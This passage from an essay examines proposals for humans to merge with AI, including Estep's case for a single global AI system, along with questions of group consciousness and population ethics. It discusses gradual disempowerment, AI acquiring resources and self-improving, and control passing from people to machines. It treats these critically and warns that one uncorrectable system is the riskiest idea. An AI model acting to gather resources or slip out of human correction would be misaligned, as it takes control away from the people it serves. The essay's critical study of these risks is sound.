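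Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

These leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. All of them reject government by AI, and all their companies sell systems that take over more human work. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful but hard to maintain. Deciding who gets what in an economy is much closer to governing than driving a car is. A state could also let AI score loan applications, assess benefit claims and draft regulations, each as a separate task, until machines were doing most of the governing. "Gradual Disempowerment"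 warns of this kind of drift.

None of these leaders proposed that people become parts of a larger individual.

### The case for merging on purpose

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, wants humans and AI to merge. Theorists of AI risk predicted that an advanced AI would protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, since doing so helps with almost any goal. Estep points out that companies already do all this for their AI systems, and increasingly let the systems help. He compares the process to a self-driving car that learns from its human driver until the driver's controls no longer work. People would hand over one decision after another, so the AI would not have to seize anything.

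Estep thinks that people who remain separate from such systems risk extinction, and that even if they survive, AI will almost certainly become better than they are at virtually everything that gives them fulfilment. He therefore recommends merger as "a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance". He also suggests that it might be rational to end the competition between the major AI systems by helping them merge into one global system, while preserving meaningful human input into its values.

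Estep is right that a few companies are setting the terms of the relationship between humans and AI without much public deliberation. But in arguing for merger, he uses the word in two ways. He says merger has already begun because language models learn from human writing and reflect human values. Merger in that sense protects nobody, just as training a model on Latin literature would preserve some Roman culture without keeping any Romans alive.

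The other sense is a hybrid of human and machine minds. Estep writes that such a hybrid could represent one person or a group of any size, and need not resemble biological humans, so it might exist after every biological human had died. Whether that counts as avoiding extinction depends on whether any person would survive the change, and Estep doesn't establish that anyone would. If the hybrid only inherited people's memories and values, it would be more like their heir than the same people still living.

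Merging with machines may also fail to keep humans from becoming irrelevant. The ancestors of oxymonads had mitochondria inside their cells but stopped needing them. Humans who became part of a machine could become dispensable in the same way if they were slower and less capable than the rest of it.

The proposal for a single global system is the riskiest part. Competition between AI companies leaves people with alternatives, even though it also pushes the companies to cut corners. If one worldwide system had bad values, people would have no alternative to it, and perhaps nobody could correct it. Estep acknowledges a "crucial uncertainty" about whether such a system would keep acquiring resources at people's expense. He expects that it would have no reason to do so once nothing threatened it, but that expectation is weak grounds for taking such a large risk.

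### Would the whole be a subject?

A loss to the parts might matter less if the whole had a very good life, but it could have such a life only if it had experiences. Being an evolutionary individual doesn't guarantee experiences, since an oak is one and probably feels nothing.

Shi suggests ways to test whether a person and an AI share a memory that both revise, which would make them what he calls a cognitive individual. For example, the person's recollections would change the AI's record of an event, and the AI's record would measurably reorganise what the person later remembers or infers. The shared memory would also have to last between sessions and be useful for many kinds of task. But passing these tests would show only that the pair thinks as a unit, and Shi warns against attributing consciousness too early.

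The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more willing to consider that groups could be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), he starts from the view that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. He imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and talk, joke and enjoy Shakespeare, but whose heads contain ten million interacting insects instead of nerve cells. He argues that most materialists should accept that such a creature is conscious, even though its parts are separate animals. They should then find it hard to deny that the United States is conscious, since it also has many interacting parts and responds to its surroundings as a unit.

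He also rejects the objection that a country can't be conscious because it doesn't reproduce. People who lived vastly longer and stopped having children would still be conscious. If that is right, a single worldwide network of people and AI could be conscious even though it failed the biological tests for an individual.

Some theories rule out a conscious whole with conscious parts. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness exists wherever a system integrates information, but that where such systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. On this view, two people in conversation do not form a third conscious subject. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) describes the disturbing consequence that if a democracy became more integrated than its citizens' brains, all the citizens would suddenly become unconscious. Schwitzgebel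 adds that a single postal vote could cause this without any voter behaving differently.

Tononi and Koch also argue that digital computers would experience next to nothing, however intelligently they behaved. On their theory, a system of humans and AI built around ordinary data centres would probably not be conscious itself, and the people in it would stay conscious.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposed a different principle for denying that groups are conscious. Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seemed ad hoc and might not exclude the groups that actually exist. Because the theories disagree so much, it would be reckless to give up anything important for a group mind that might not exist.

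### Many subjects, one or none

Even if the facts about consciousness were known, philosophers who study population ethics would still disagree about which outcome was best. The invented figures below show each subject's level of well-being, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for that subject.

| Outcome | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion separate people, at 10 each | 100 billion | 10 |
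| Ten billion people as parts, at 8 each, in a whole that feels nothing | 80 billion | 8 |
| The same people, in a whole that is also a subject, at 1 million | 80.001 billion | 8.0001 |
| One large subject, at 1 million, and no people | 1 million | 1 million |
| No subjects | 0 | None |

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being overall. Replacing ten billion people with one large subject would be an improvement only if that subject had more than ten billion times the well-being of one person. The subject could make up some of the difference by lasting longer. If the figures were per century and humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years, a subject at 1 million would have to last ten billion years to match humanity's total, about twice as long as the Sun has left. The total view could more easily favour replacing people with a very large number of happy AI systems,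 if AI can be happy.

The average view gives nearly the opposite answer. It ranks the one large subject far above the ten billion people, even though the total is more than 99.99% lower, which looks like a reason to doubt the view. The ranking reverses if the average includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at 10 each. Adding the large subject raises the average to 10.00001, while adding ten billion more people at 11 each raises it to about 10.09. The average view also has no clear way to rank a world without subjects, because there is nothing to average.

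The figures leave out autonomy unless it is part of well-being. Someone who thinks self-government matters in itself could prefer ten billion free people with a well-being of 8 to ten billion managed people with a well-being of 10.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, it is seriously wrong to kill people or make them unconscious to create a larger mind. If that mind is never created, the happiness it would have had doesn't count as a loss, since nobody exists to miss out on it.

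But these views have trouble objecting to slow change. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. If incorporation took centuries, the people who lived as parts would be different people from those who would otherwise have existed. As long as their lives were worth living, it would be hard to say the change had made them worse off. The same reasoning applies if humanity gradually has fewer children until nobody is left, because people who are never born can't be worse off. A strict person-affecting view could then object only on behalf of people who lived through the change, such as those who wanted grandchildren and had none.
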